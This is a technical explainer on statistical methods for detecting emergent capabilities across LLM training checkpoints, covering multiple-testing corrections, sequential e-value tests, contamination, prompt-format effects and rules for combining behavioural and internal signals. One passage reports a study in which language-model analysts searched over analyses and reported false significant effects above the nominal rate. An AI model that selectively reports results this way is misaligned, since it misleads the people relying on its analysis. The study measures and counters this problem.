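Benjamini-Hochberg's guarantee holds when the tests are independent or have a common form of positive dependence, in which false positives tend to occur together. Scores on different tasks can also move in opposite directions, for example if a change in the training data improves programming and harms translation. Benjamini-Yekutieli is valid in that case too, but with 120 tests its thresholds are 5.4 times stricter.

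Another option is to simulate all the series together. In each artificial data set, the tester keeps the correlations between tasks, searches every series and records the strongest result. A break in the real data must be stronger than the strongest result in 95% of the artificial data sets. This controls the family-wise error rate without treating correlated tasks as independent, if the simulated correlations are realistic. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) compares eleven strategies for AI evaluations, including several resampling methods of this kind.

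### Fewer tests or stricter thresholds

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, compared testing every step of a series with pooling the steps between change points. Their steps are parts of a model's written reasoning, not training checkpoints, but the statistical problem of finding jumps in a long, noisy series is similar. After each step, they sampled 50 continuations and measured how often the model reached its original final answer. A jump in that share marks a step that influenced the answer.

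They then simulated flat series and series with one jump, matched to the lengths and levels of real series from four set-ups. These were three sizes of the Qwen3 model, and the smallest again with its longer "thinking" mode on. The per-step method tested each pair of neighbouring points for a change of more than 10 percentage points, at the 5% level. The pooling method used PELT to divide each series into flat segments and combined all the samples within a segment. It kept a jump only if the probability that it exceeded 10 points was at least 95% and it could be located at a single step.

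| Method | Flat series with a false report | 15-point jumps found | 20-point jumps found | 30-point jumps found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every step, uncorrected | 14–25% | 18–19% | 38–42% | 81–82% |
| Every step, Benjamini-Hochberg | at most 0.2% | at most 1.3% | at most 4.8% | at most 33% |
| Pooled between change points | 0.013–0.037% | 46–54% | 73–77% | 96% |

The correction removed nearly all the false reports, but also most of the power. Two sets of 50 samples are too small. When the share is near 50%, comparing them gives 80% power only for changes of about 28 percentage points or more, and no correction can make up for that. A segment of 25 steps has 1,250 samples, which is enough to detect much smaller jumps.

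The difference also appeared in real answers. When the researchers split each step's samples into two halves, 97–99% of the jumps that the pooling method found in one half also appeared in the other, compared with 10–36% for the uncorrected per-step test.

The simulations favour pooling because they consist of flat levels and sudden jumps, as the method assumes. In a separate simulation, the share climbed steadily over five steps, but the method still placed the change at a single step in 81% of the series. This is another reason for an emergence detector to subtract the smooth null curve before running PELT.

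Testing items one at a time can still work when the changes are large. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) trained models of two sizes to judge, before answering, whether they could solve a question. They trained each size once on mathematics and once on science. To see whether this training had also changed which questions the models could solve, they compared all four trained models with the originals on 490 mathematics questions and 722 programming problems, a total of 4,848 comparisons.

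For each comparison, the researchers sampled 32 answers before training and 32 after, and applied Fisher's exact test, which is suited to small counts. At the 5% level, up to about 240 comparisons could have been positive by chance. After a Benjamini-Hochberg correction across all the comparisons, 32 remained significant, all in programming. With a 5% false discovery rate, one or two of those would typically be false positives.

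The correction made each test very strict. With 32 results reported, a p-value had to be below about 0.00033. If the original model solved a question in 16 of 32 attempts, the trained one had to solve it in at least 30, or at most 2, to count as changed. The study is therefore good evidence that few questions changed drastically, but it can't show that the other 4,816 stayed the same, as the researchers acknowledge. A developer looking for a modest gain should combine the questions in each task before testing. Tests this strict would nearly always miss a gain of 10 points on every question, but the gain would be obvious in the average over several hundred questions.

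### Looking again after every checkpoint

A developer who repeats a change-point test after each new checkpoint has many chances to get a false positive. Suppose the developer adds an equal batch of results each time and tests the accumulated total at the 5% level. After 50 tests, the chance of at least one false positive is about 32%. It would be 92% if the tests were independent, but each one reuses the data from those before it.

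Alpha spending spreads the permitted 5% false positive probability over the planned run. The tester decides in advance how much of it each stage may use, then calculates a threshold for each look that accounts for the data it shares with earlier looks. One common rule, from O'Brien and Fleming, permits about 0.6% by halfway and keeps the rest for later, so early alarms need very strong evidence. The method suits a run with a fixed length, but a developer who extends training beyond the planned end has none of the 5% left for further tests.

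Online false discovery control suits a sequence of separate tests when nobody knows how many there will be, such as a new benchmark every week. In many versions, each test uses part of an error budget and each positive result returns some of it, so the threshold loosens after a positive result and tightens during a long run without one. The tester can decide on each result as it arrives, without waiting to sort all the p-values.

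Rules for continuously monitoring many series, such as CUSUM, will eventually give a false alarm, and the tester chooses how long this takes on average. Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2025), in *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection*, point out that if nothing has changed and the tester stops at the first alarm, everything reported is false, so the worst-case false discovery rate is 100% even if the average wait is 10,000 observations. They propose instead to limit the error in proportion to the expected monitoring time. For a 5% error over a run expected to last 50 checkpoints, the limit is 0.1% per checkpoint.

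Monitoring more series also makes false alarms more frequent. If CUSUM gives a false alarm on one series every 1,000 checkpoints on average, 40 independent series will produce about one every 25 checkpoints. The tester can compensate by making the rule for each series stricter, though this delays detection. Halme and Koivunen (2026) report in *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* that the shortest achievable delay grows with the logarithm of the average time to a false alarm, when that time is long. Raising that average from 1,000 checkpoints to 40,000 therefore lengthens the delay by only about half.

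### A running bet against the trend

An e-value is a non-negative number whose average is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) describes it as the winnings of someone who bets against the null hypothesis in a game that is fair if the hypothesis is true. Large winnings are evidence against the hypothesis, and the bettor may stop at any time.

Suppose the earlier trend predicts that a model will answer at most 20% of a task's questions correctly, and the tester suspects that the rate has risen to 40%. The tester starts with a stake of 1. Each correct answer multiplies the stake by 0.4/0.2 = 2, and each wrong answer multiplies it by 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. If the true rate is 20%, the average multiplier is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 0.75 = 1, so the stake stays the same on average. If the true rate is lower, the stake shrinks on average.

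In this invented example, the model answers ten new questions at each checkpoint:

| Checkpoint | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers out of ten | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Multiplier | 0.40 | 1.07 | 2.85 | 7.59 | 2.85 |
| Running total | 0.40 | 0.43 | 1.22 | 9.25 | 26.3 |

The tester raises the alarm when the total reaches 1/α, which is 20 for a 5% error rate. This happens at the fifth checkpoint. Under the null hypothesis, the average total cannot exceed 1 whatever stopping rule the tester uses. The total can therefore reach 20 in at most one run in twenty, because otherwise a tester who stopped there would average more than 1. This limit on false alarms, known as Ville's inequality, covers all the looks together. *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs* (2026) notes that a bet of this kind is equivalent to Wald's much older sequential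 probability ratio test without its lower limit for accepting the null hypothesis.

The freedom to stop at any time makes the test less powerful. The model answered 18 of 50 questions correctly, and a single test planned for exactly 50 questions would give a p-value of about 0.6%. The running total of 26.3 guarantees only that the error rate is at most 3.8%. In return, the tester could have stopped earlier or continued for another 100 checkpoints. *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) recommends methods that allow this for deployed models, which people query repeatedly and whose monitoring has no natural end.

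The guarantee holds only if the bet is fair. If ordinary progress raises the pass rate to 25%, the average multiplier is above 1 and false alarms can exceed 5%. The tester must therefore update the predicted rate as the trend rises, and fix both the prediction and the bet before seeing each answer. Each checkpoint should use new questions, because reusing a fixed set counts the same lucky selection repeatedly. When questions are related, the tester can place one bet on each independent group, as *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* (2026) recommends.

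If the change comes late, the tester may already have lost almost the whole stake. One solution is to divide the initial stake equally among 50 bets, each starting at a different checkpoint. The bet that starts when the change happens must then grow about 1,000-fold instead of 20-fold. At four correct answers per checkpoint, this takes seven checkpoints instead of three.

For 40 tasks, the Bonferroni version reports a task only if its total is at least 800. The e-value version of Benjamini-Hochberg reports k tasks if each has a total of at least 800/k, so four tasks need only 200 each. It controls the false discovery rate at the time of stopping, however the tasks depend on each other, as long as each bet remains fair given the results on all of them.

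### Undeclared choices and preregistration

A correction accounts only for the tests that the tester counts. Suppose a tester tries three metrics, four prompts and five time windows on each of the 120 series, and reports the combination with the clearest break. The family then has 7,200 tests, and a correction for 120 is far too weak. Each choice may look reasonable by itself, so the tester may not notice that they were searching.

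In *Recursively Self-Improving LLM Agents with Causality-Driven Exploration*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of such a search when language models do the analysis. They took real outcomes from databases such as Amazon reviews and Formula 1 results, and randomly assigned each customer, driver or other unit to a "treatment" that did nothing, so any significant effect was false. Eleven models each analysed 240 of these experiments. Over ten rounds, a model could see the estimated effect and p-value and change which facts about the past it adjusted for. It could then choose which analysis to report to a product team.

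The nominal error rate was 5%, but the models reported a significant effect in 9.6–12.5% of the experiments, or 11.1% overall. Their first analyses, chosen before they saw any results, had a rate of 7.5%. The search therefore added about 3.6 points, and the other 2.5 points above the nominal rate have another cause. Ten independent analyses would have given at least one false positive about 40% of the time. The increase was much smaller here, probably because all ten analyses used the same outcomes and gave similar answers. A search over metrics, prompts and windows could produce more false positives if its options differ more.

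He and colleagues then divided each experiment into ten batches and required the analyst to fix the analysis of each batch before seeing its outcomes, so those outcomes could influence only the analysis of later batches. Under this rule, the false positive rate fell to 6.8%, about the same as without any search. When the researchers reanalysed the complete data with the same programs and reported the most significant result, the rate rose again to 8.8–12.1%. Since the programs were the same, the protection came from fixing each analysis before seeing the outcomes. A developer can apply the rule to a training run by fixing the analysis of each checkpoint before scoring it.

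Preregistration extends this rule to the whole study. Before seeing the results, the tester writes down the analysis and deposits a dated copy that nobody can alter. The plan should record the settings that must be fixed before the bootstrap, such as the null curve, along with the tasks, prompts and metrics, the family of tests and its correction, and the stopping rule. If two prompts seem equally good, the tester can register both and count both in the correction. The tester may still run other analyses, but should report them as exploratory and confirm anything interesting on new data.

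Registering an analysis plan does not fix a bad null curve. It also offers little protection if the tester already knows the results, which is likely with public checkpoints such as Pythia's because many papers have reported their scores. In that case, the tester should register the analysis for new seeds or new questions. Someone outside the project should hold the plan, because a developer who keeps several private versions can publish whichever one fits the results.

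## How can a detector avoid fitting one benchmark?

A detector can fit a single benchmark in two ways. The model may have learned the benchmark's questions or format, so its score jumps without a matching gain in the ability. Or the tester may have tuned the detector's thresholds on the benchmark, so they work only there. Fixing the first problem requires new questions and other formats, and fixing the second requires benchmarks that weren't used for tuning. Adding questions to the same benchmark or tightening the significance level doesn't fix either problem.

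### Leaked questions and familiar formats

Contamination is overlap between a model's training data and the test questions. *BAITBENCH* (2026) lists several routes, including direct copies, paraphrases that a search for matching text will miss, and other datasets built from the benchmark. Contamination can look just like emergence in a training run, because the score may rise between two checkpoints when the model trains on the leaked questions.

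Developers can check whether their training data overlaps with a benchmark. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) checks 1,535 training tasks against 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks for shared passages, near-duplicates and similar meanings. Outsiders rarely have the training data, but they can write new questions of the same kind and difficulty. If the gain came from leaked questions, it should be much smaller on the new ones.

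In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) describe a second problem, which they call training on the test task. A developer may add exam-style questions to the training data, or choose the data mixture that gives the best benchmark scores, without including any test questions. They regard this as acceptable, or at least unavoidable, but it makes models hard to compare, and new questions in the old format will not reveal it.

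The format of a multiple-choice test can greatly affect a model's score. Usually, the prompt lists lettered options and the model has to produce the right letter. In the cloze format, the prompt contains only the question, and the tester compares the probabilities the model gives to the text of each option. The lettered format requires an extra skill, matching letters to options, which small models often lack. *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) collected published scores on ARC Challenge. Llama2-13B and Llama3-8B scored 59.4% and 60.2% in the cloze format, but 67.6% and 78.6% with lettered options. A tester would therefore see an 11-point gain from one generation to the next using only lettered options, but almost none using only the cloze format.

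The cloze format favours short answers unless the tester corrects for length, and it cannot handle an option such as "none of the above".

### Emergence after equal preparation

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested 56 models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. At equal training compute, models trained after November 2023 scored about 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K than older ones. They then fine-tuned every model (trained it a little further) on the same data, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. Afterwards, the differences between old and new models were small and not statistically significant.

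Contamination is unlikely to explain the original gap on MMLU. The newer models lost their advantage when the researchers put MMLU into the cloze format. They gained one on ARC Challenge and the common-sense test HellaSwag when the researchers rewrote those benchmarks from cloze to lettered options. Leaked questions would probably have helped in both formats.

To locate the point of emergence, they fitted a curve that stays at chance until the training compute C passes a threshold, and then rises in a straight line:

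accuracy = chance + α·max(0, log C − c),

where c is the logarithm of the compute at which the rise begins. Among the older models, accuracy on MMLU began to rise at about 10²² operations. After fine-tuning on 64,000 examples, it began to rise at about 6 × 10²⁰, roughly a seventeenth of the compute. A plain straight line also fitted much better, with R² rising from 0.63 to 0.95.

Replacing accuracy with the Brier score did not remove the original jump, but cloze prompts made the curve smoother even with accuracy as the score. This may help explain why Du and colleagues still found a bend in MMLU under smooth scores. The bend may partly reflect a change in the ability to answer lettered questions, which no scoring rule can separate from knowledge of the subject.

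A jump in scores in one format therefore supports a claim only about that format, though it may still matter to anyone who uses the model that way. However, equal scores after fine-tuning do not prove that the models were equally able before it, because hundreds of thousands of worked mathematics problems may teach both mathematics and the format of GSM8K.

### How fine-tuning moves the point of emergence

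Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, used the same effect to forecast emergence. They fine-tuned checkpoints of OpenLLaMA models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters and plotted accuracy against pre-training loss. Fine-tuned models began to improve at a higher loss, which means earlier in training, and more fine-tuning data moved that point earlier still. With D fine-tuning examples, the loss at which accuracy begins to rise follows

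E(D) = k(log D)^α + C,

where k, α and C are fitted constants. To predict when an ordinary prompted model will improve, they set D to the number of worked examples in the prompt.

The researchers predicted the point of emergence on four benchmarks to within 0.1 nats, the unit of loss, using only the 3-billion-parameter checkpoints, which scored near chance when prompted. The forecasts used models trained with about a quarter of the compute needed for emergence on MMLU and GSM8K, and about half on CommonsenseQA and CoLA, a test of grammar. An error of 0.1 nats can be substantial, though. For LLaMA 2, the researchers estimate that lowering the loss by about 0.15 nats would require growing the model from 70 billion to 325 billion parameters. Smaller models need less growth for the same reduction.

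These results mean that failure with one prompt is weak evidence that an ability is far off. If fine-tuning on a few hundred examples is enough to produce the ability, a developer worried about misuse should treat it as within reach. Snell and colleagues do not know whether fine-tuning speeds up a real internal change or exposes an ability the model already has. Tracking both the prompted score and the score after a fixed amount of fine-tuning can still help a tester interpret a jump. If only the prompted score jumps, the model has probably become easier to prompt. If both jump, the format is a less likely explanation.

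The fine-tuning data must be the same for every model, because the choice of data has a large effect on scores. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) fine-tuned one model on 1,000 examples from each of four datasets, and its accuracy on a set of 500 mathematics problems varied by more than 16 points depending on the dataset. They propose an alternative that needs one labelled example. They train the model first on that example, then on the benchmark's questions without the answers, rewarding responses that match the model's own most common answer. After this training, specialised versions of a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model lost nearly all of their average 27-point lead over the original.

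Wang and Heckel's method is less suitable for detecting the very start of an ability. A model that nearly always fails will often settle on a wrong answer and learn to repeat it. Wang and Heckel acknowledge that the model needs some initial competence.

### The same facts in six formats

In *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026) tested whether a model that learns a fact in one format can use it in others. They followed 230 facts, such as the capital of France, through 105 checkpoints of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model. Each fact appeared in six formats: completing a sentence, filling a blank, answering an open question, choosing the right option, choosing the wrong one, and judging whether a statement is true.

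If the model kept one shared copy of each fact, it should be able to use any fact it knows in every format it has mastered. The fact appeared late or never in 47.9% of the 1,031 combinations of fact and format that the researchers could test. But they counted a format as mastered once the model could retrieve a quarter of the facts in it. If the model learned a format gradually, many known facts would appear late for that reason alone.

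A second test is less open to this objection. The researchers modelled the log-probability of each answer as one term for the fact plus one for the format. In the final model, 23% of the variance came from particular combinations of fact and format, which neither term can explain. Facts that first appeared in formats where the model had to write the answer usually appeared in the other formats too, but the reverse was less reliable. At least one of a detector's tests should therefore require the model to write the answer.

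### Tune, freeze and confirm

Even with several formats, a tester can still fit the detector to the tests. Suppose the tester tries 20 threshold settings on 40 series that contain no real jump, and each setting has a true false alarm rate of 5%. If the settings behave independently, there is a 94% chance that at least one raises no alarm in any of the 40 series. The tester would pick that setting and believe it never gives false alarms. In practice, similar settings make similar errors, which lowers this chance but does not eliminate it.

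The tester can avoid this by separating the tests used to tune the detector from those used to confirm a result:

1. Define the capability before choosing any tests. "Adds two four-digit numbers, however the question is worded" is a definition, while "scores well on this arithmetic benchmark" is not.
2. Build parallel tests, which measure the same capability with different questions and formats. For addition, these could be bare sums, sums in words, short stories and lettered options. Write new questions, check them for overlap with the training data if possible, and use earlier models to check that the tests are about equally hard.
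3. Divide the tests into a tuning group and a confirmation group, each with more than one format. Keep questions from the same source or template together.
4. Use only the tuning group to choose the prompts, smooth curve, thresholds and smallest jump worth reporting.
5. Freeze these choices, and write down how many confirmation tests must show the jump and how close together in training the jumps must be.
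6. Run the confirmation tests once and report all the results, including failures.

If the tester adjusts a threshold after a disappointing result, the confirmation group has become part of the tuning group, and a second attempt needs new confirmation tests. *BAITBENCH* describes this reuse as a form of contamination through the evaluator, because repeated queries reveal information about the hidden test even if nobody sees its questions.

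A tester with few benchmarks can check the tuning method by leaving each one out in turn. With five benchmarks, the tester tunes the thresholds on four, freezes them, applies them to the fifth, and repeats this until each benchmark has been left out once. A detector that works on four benchmarks but fails badly on the fifth may depend on something peculiar to those four. The five results are not independent, since any two rounds share three tuning benchmarks. The tester still needs the final confirmation, because thresholds tuned on all five benchmarks have not yet been tested on an unseen one, and fitted thresholds can fail to transfer to a new domain.

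### Pooling benchmarks into one ability

Parallel tests differ in difficulty and in the score a model gets by guessing, so averaging their accuracies can mislead. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for human exams, puts the results on a common scale. It gives each model an ability θ and each question a difficulty b and a discrimination a:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b))).

A model whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering it correctly. If its ability is one unit higher, the chance is 73% when the question's discrimination, a, is 1 and 88% when a is 2, so questions with high discrimination separate strong models from weak ones more sharply.

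*Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) estimates a and b from earlier models, holds them fixed, and finds the θ that best explains a new model's answers. Two checkpoints can then answer different questions and still receive comparable scores, as long as other models have already answered those questions. The tester can look for a break in θ as in any other score. Evaluations of language models usually have many questions and few models, which leaves a and b uncertain, so *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) uses prior distributions to keep the estimates away from extreme values.

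A single ability can describe general progress well. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, fine-tuned 61 models separately for each of 24 benchmarks. Two benchmarks typically ranked about 76% of model pairs in the same order before fine-tuning and about 88% afterwards. After fine-tuning, one underlying factor explained 86% of the variance in the scores.

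But pooling can hide a narrow new skill. Suppose a pool has 1,000 questions, of which 20 test a skill that no earlier model had. A new model gets 18 of those 20 right instead of none, and still answers 60% of the others correctly. Its overall accuracy rises from 58.8% to 60.6%. If every question has a discrimination of 1, the ordinary questions have difficulty 0 and the new ones have difficulty 4, then the estimated ability θ rises from 0.40 to 0.48. That increase is smaller than the standard error of the difference between two such estimates, about 0.09.

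The skill is obvious in the individual answers. With θ at 0.48, the formula predicts fewer than one correct answer on the 20 questions, but the model got 18 right. The tester should therefore compare predicted and observed scores for each group of questions, as well as look for a break in θ. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) uses a related check that compares groups of models with the same estimated ability. If one group does better on a question, that question probably measures something besides the shared ability.

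The same study also fits statistical models with up to ten separate abilities and compares how well they predict answers held back from the fitting. Extra abilities can reduce dilution, but only if the earlier data contain some sign of the skill. If every earlier AI model failed all 20 questions, the data contain no pattern of successes that could identify a separate ability. A developer worried about a narrow skill such as software exploitation should therefore track it in its own series from the start.

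### Does the order of learning carry over to other models?

A tester also needs to know whether a pattern found in one model applies to the next. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tracked how models from four families, with 410 million to 13 billion parameters, performed on 91 tasks during training. The tasks included copying, translation, logic and arithmetic, and 38 combined simpler tasks, such as translating a word and then reversing its letters.

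The order in which tasks reached 80% accuracy was similar across models. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones, averaged 0.81 over 45 pairs of models and never fell below 0.64. But the tasks covered a very wide range. Almost any two models will learn to copy text before they learn multi-step arithmetic, so the high average does not show that the order of similar tasks is equally stable. Tasks that neither model in a pair learned also tied for last in both orders, which can raise the correlation.

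The agreement depended on the definition of emergence. When the researchers instead defined it as the point where a model reached half or 80% of its own best score, the average correlation fell to about 0.5 and the lowest to 0.08. They suggest that a weak model can reach half of its best score while still being poor at the task. A detector that compares models should therefore use the same fixed accuracy threshold for all of them.

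A developer could use the typical order in which skills emerge to decide which tests to prepare next. The order is less useful for spotting suspicious results, such as a combined skill that appears before its parts because its questions leaked. Liu and colleagues found that a combined task emerged before at least one of its parts in 22 of the 76 cases they counted, so a reversed order is only weak evidence of a leak.

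They also predicted how accuracy on a combined task would change during training, without using that task's own scores. They extracted a vector for each task from the model's activations and estimated the missing curve from tasks with similar vectors. The average R² was between 0.68 and 0.84, depending on the model. When they used only simple tasks, the shape of the curve was often still about right, but the error in its level grew for every model. For OLMo-2 13B, R² was 0.86, but the average error rose from about 10 to 24 percentage points, too much to predict when a score will cross a threshold. The vectors come only from prompts the model answered correctly, so the method cannot forecast a skill the model has never shown.

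### What four model sizes can show

In *Measuring Emergent Capabilities of LLMs for Software Engineering*, O'Brien, Rodriguez-Cardenas and colleagues (2024) built a detector called EmergentEval and found no evidence of emergence in three software tasks. They tested CodeGen models with 350 million, 2.7 billion, 6.1 billion and 16.1 billion parameters on 100 examples each of fixing bugs, translating Java into C#, and describing code changes. They scored the answers by exact match and by measures of similarity to a reference answer.

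EmergentEval fits a straight line to each score against the number of parameters and reports emergence if the typical deviation from the line exceeds 0.10, on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers chose this threshold in advance, using artificial examples of smooth and sudden growth. Nearly all the deviations in the real data were below 0.06.

The threshold makes the test very insensitive to jumps. If the three smaller models score zero, the largest must score above 68% for the root mean square deviation to exceed 0.10, or above 83% for the mean absolute error to exceed it. A rise from zero to 60% would therefore count as ordinary growth. The largest model is so far from the others on the parameter axis that the fitted line tilts towards it and follows most of the jump. If the two largest models had the same score, exceeding the threshold would still require a score of at least 33% or 39%,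 depending on the measure.

A standard significance test would also be unlikely to detect a shift with only four points. A Chow test for a shift at a position chosen in advance has one degree of freedom left to estimate the noise, so F would have to exceed 161 to be significant at the 5% level. Exact match was also of little help, because nearly every score was zero and 100 questions are too few to show small improvements when accuracy is near zero.

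The only deviations above 0.10 came from a fall in performance. On altered bug-fixing examples, the largest model did much worse with one of the prompts because it wrote a comment on the first line and more conventionally formatted code below it, while the test harness required all the code to be on one line. The format changed the score, as it can in a multiple-choice test.

O'Brien and colleagues say their result supports the view that emergence may be an illusion. The result is only weak evidence for that view, because their detector would have missed all but enormous jumps and, as they note, Wei and colleagues mostly saw emergence in larger models. O'Brien and colleagues suggest adding intermediate checkpoints, which would give the regression more points. Sampling repeatedly and testing the code by running it, instead of comparing it with one reference answer, could also show whether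 success rates were rising while exact match stayed at zero.

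## How should the three kinds of signal be combined into one decision?

A detector should report separately whether the capability is usable, whether progress broke from its trend, and whether the model changed internally. It should declare a regime shift only when the thresholded score, the smooth score and the internal measurement all break from their null curves at about the same time. That rule makes false alarms rare but misses many real shifts, so a looser rule is better for choosing which capabilities to examine further.

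### What each pattern supports

In this table, a break is a significant departure from the null curve for that series.

| Thresholded score | Smooth score | Internal measurement | What the pattern supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break | None found | None found | A scoring effect, or a change in how the model writes its answers; the capability may still have become usable |
| None found | Break | None found | Faster progress that does not yet produce right answers |
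| None found | None found | Break | A possible precursor, or an unrelated reorganisation |
| Break | Break | None found | A real change in behaviour; the internal change may be gradual, or the diagnostic may miss it |
| None found | Break | Break | A possible early stage of a regime shift |
| Break | None found | Break | A possible real change, with a smooth score that does not cover the model's new way of answering |
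| Break | Break | Break | A regime shift |
| None found | None found | None found | Ordinary progress, or tests with too little power |

Failing to detect a break in a signal is weak evidence that the signal didn't change. Suppose all three signals changed, and each test independently has an 80% chance of detecting the change. The tester will find all three breaks 51% of the time, exactly two 38% of the time, and one or none 10% of the time. Many cases with two detected breaks will therefore be complete regime shifts in which one test missed a break.

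An internal change also doesn't have to be abrupt. Barez and colleagues stress that a model's behaviour and internals need not change together or equally sharply. For example, the circuit behind grokking grows gradually, so a test for a sudden internal change could miss it.

Even breaks in all three signals do not show that the internal change produced the ability. To establish that, Zhao asks for a feature or circuit that predicts the ability, and for experiments showing that disabling it removes the ability and restoring its activations brings the ability back. Zhao also asks for a simplified mathematical model that predicts where the threshold lies. Few capabilities would meet this standard today, so a report of internal change should state whether anyone has intervened on the mechanism.

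### Three findings before one verdict

A single yes-or-no output can mislead a developer, because a regime shift doesn't always make a capability usable, and a capability can become usable without one. Suppose a model improves smoothly at exploiting software vulnerabilities until it succeeds on 90% of the test problems. A regime-shift detector would correctly output "no", even though the developer urgently needs new safeguards.

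The developer should also respond differently to each finding. Usability affects decisions about safeguards and release. A break in progress makes forecasts from the old trend unreliable, so the developer should test more often. An internal change is a reason to save more checkpoints and investigate the mechanism. Barez and colleagues recommend deciding before training what range is acceptable for each monitored quantity and what to do if it leaves that range. They know of no published system that carries out the whole cycle of monitoring, intervening and re-evaluating at scale.

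Testing for usability requires a fixed threshold rather than a trend. For a helpful skill, the tester might call the model usable only if the lower end of the confidence interval for its pass rate is above 80%. For a dangerous skill, it is safer to assume the model is usable unless the upper end of the interval is below a much lower threshold.

### Requiring every signal to pass

Under a conjunction rule, the detector reports a regime shift only if all three tests are significant. The combined p-value is the largest of the three, and it needs no correction for multiple testing. If the internal measurement has not changed, the rule can give a false alarm only when the internal test does, which happens at most 5% of the time at the 5% level. The same argument applies to the other two signals, however strongly the signals depend on one another.

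The FDA, which regulates medicines in the United States, applies the same rule when a drug must improve two outcomes, called co-primary endpoints. It notes that requiring both makes wrongly concluding that a drug works less likely than with a single endpoint, but may increase the chance of missing a real benefit. According to Hogan Lovells' *FDA explains how to use secondary endpoints in clinical trials*, the agency requires no multiplicity adjustment in this case, because the drug has to succeed on both.

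Requiring all three tests to detect a shift greatly reduces power. If the tests are independent and each has 80% power, the chance that all three detect a real shift is 0.8³, or 51%. To raise that chance to 80%, each test would need about 93% power. Signals from the same checkpoint tend to err together, which makes it somewhat more likely that all three tests detect the shift, but the chance of that can never exceed the power of the weakest test.

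Requiring all three signals to change makes false alarms very rare when nothing has changed. Three independent tests at the 5% level would all be wrong together only once in 8,000 cases. The false alarm rate approaches 5% only when two signals have clearly changed and the third has not. Howe designed one experiment so that the internal signal would form even without the ability. In the ten runs where the ability could not appear, the internal signal alone raised a false alarm every time, but requiring a behavioural signal as well produced no false alarms.

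### Two signals out of three

A tester who finds the conjunction rule too strict can test whether at least two signals changed. Statisticians call this a partial conjunction test. Benjamini and Heller introduced it in 2008, and one of their applications used brain scans to find regions that are active in at least a chosen number of mental tasks. *Replicability Analysis for Natural Language Processing* (2017) uses it to test whether one algorithm outperforms another on at least a given number of datasets.

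*Testing partial conjunction hypotheses under dependency, with applications to meta-analysis* (Bogomolov, 2021) gives a version that works under any dependence between the signals. To claim that at least u of n signals changed, the tester multiplies the u-th smallest p-value by n − u + 1. For at least two of three signals, this is twice the second-smallest p-value.

The doubling is necessary because the tester does not know which signals are unchanged. Suppose the smooth score has changed and the other two signals have not. If the smooth score tests as significant, a significant result from either of the other two is enough to produce a false claim of two changes. Testing each signal at 2.5% keeps the chance of that false claim at or below 5%.

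The following table compares the possible rules when all three signals have really changed. It assumes independent one-sided tests with normally distributed noise, each with 80% power at the 5% level. The last column applies a Bonferroni correction for 40 capabilities, which lowers the threshold for the combined p-value to 0.00125.

| Claim | Combined p-value | Detected, one capability tested | Detected, 40 capabilities tested |
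|---|---|---|---|
| At least one signal changed | 3 × the smallest | 95% | 48% |
| At least two changed | 2 × the second-smallest | 78% | 13% |
| All three changed | The largest | 51% | 3% |

With 40 capabilities, the conjunction rule would miss nearly every shift of this size. The rule is this strict because the correction guards against a 5% false alarm rate, which the rule rarely reaches when most capabilities have not changed at all. *Detecting Multiple Replicating Signals using Adaptive Filtering Procedures* (2016) describes the same problem in genetics, where researchers test many genes in several studies and standard corrections can be severely conservative.

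The developer can avoid much of this loss by scanning all 40 capabilities for a change in at least one signal, then applying the conjunction rule to new data from the few candidates. The scan can use the Benjamini-Hochberg method. Bogomolov proves that the method still controls the false discovery rate with these combined p-values if the p-values of different capabilities are independent or positively dependent in a suitable sense. The signals within a capability can depend on one another in any way.

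The tester can also test for at least one change, then at least two, then all three. *Discussion of "Multiple Testing for Exploratory Research"* (2012) explains that the last claim to pass before the first failure gives a lower confidence bound on the number of real changes. If the three p-values are 0.004, 0.02 and 0.30, the combined values are 0.012, 0.04 and 0.30, so the tester can say with 95% confidence that at least two signals changed.

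Breaks in both scores could satisfy the two-of-three rule without any evidence of internal change. If the tester wants an internal change and a change in at least one score, a valid p-value is the larger of the internal p-value and twice the smaller score p-value. If the three tests are independent and each has 80% power, this rule detects 73% of shifts that affect all three signals.

### Why Fisher's method is unsuitable

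Fisher's method combines several p-values into one measure of evidence. It adds up −2 log p over the tests and compares the total with a chi-square distribution. For three p-values with product P, the combined p-value is

P × (1 + L + L²/2), where L = −log P.

Fisher's method tests the hypothesis that no signal changed, so rejecting that hypothesis shows only that at least one did. Suppose the thresholded score has a p-value of 0.0001 and the other two signals have 0.5 and 0.6. Fisher's method gives a combined p-value of 0.002, even though only the thresholded score provides evidence of a change. The conjunction rule uses the largest p-value, 0.6, so it would not report a regime shift.

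Fisher's method also assumes that the p-values are independent, which is unlikely when they come from the same checkpoint. The thresholded and smooth scores may use the same questions, and a temporary fluctuation in the parameters can affect both scores and the activations. In the extreme case where all three tests always give the same p-value, Fisher's method counts one piece of evidence three times. Three p-values of 0.05 would then combine to 0.006, and a nominal 5% test would have a false alarm rate of 12%.

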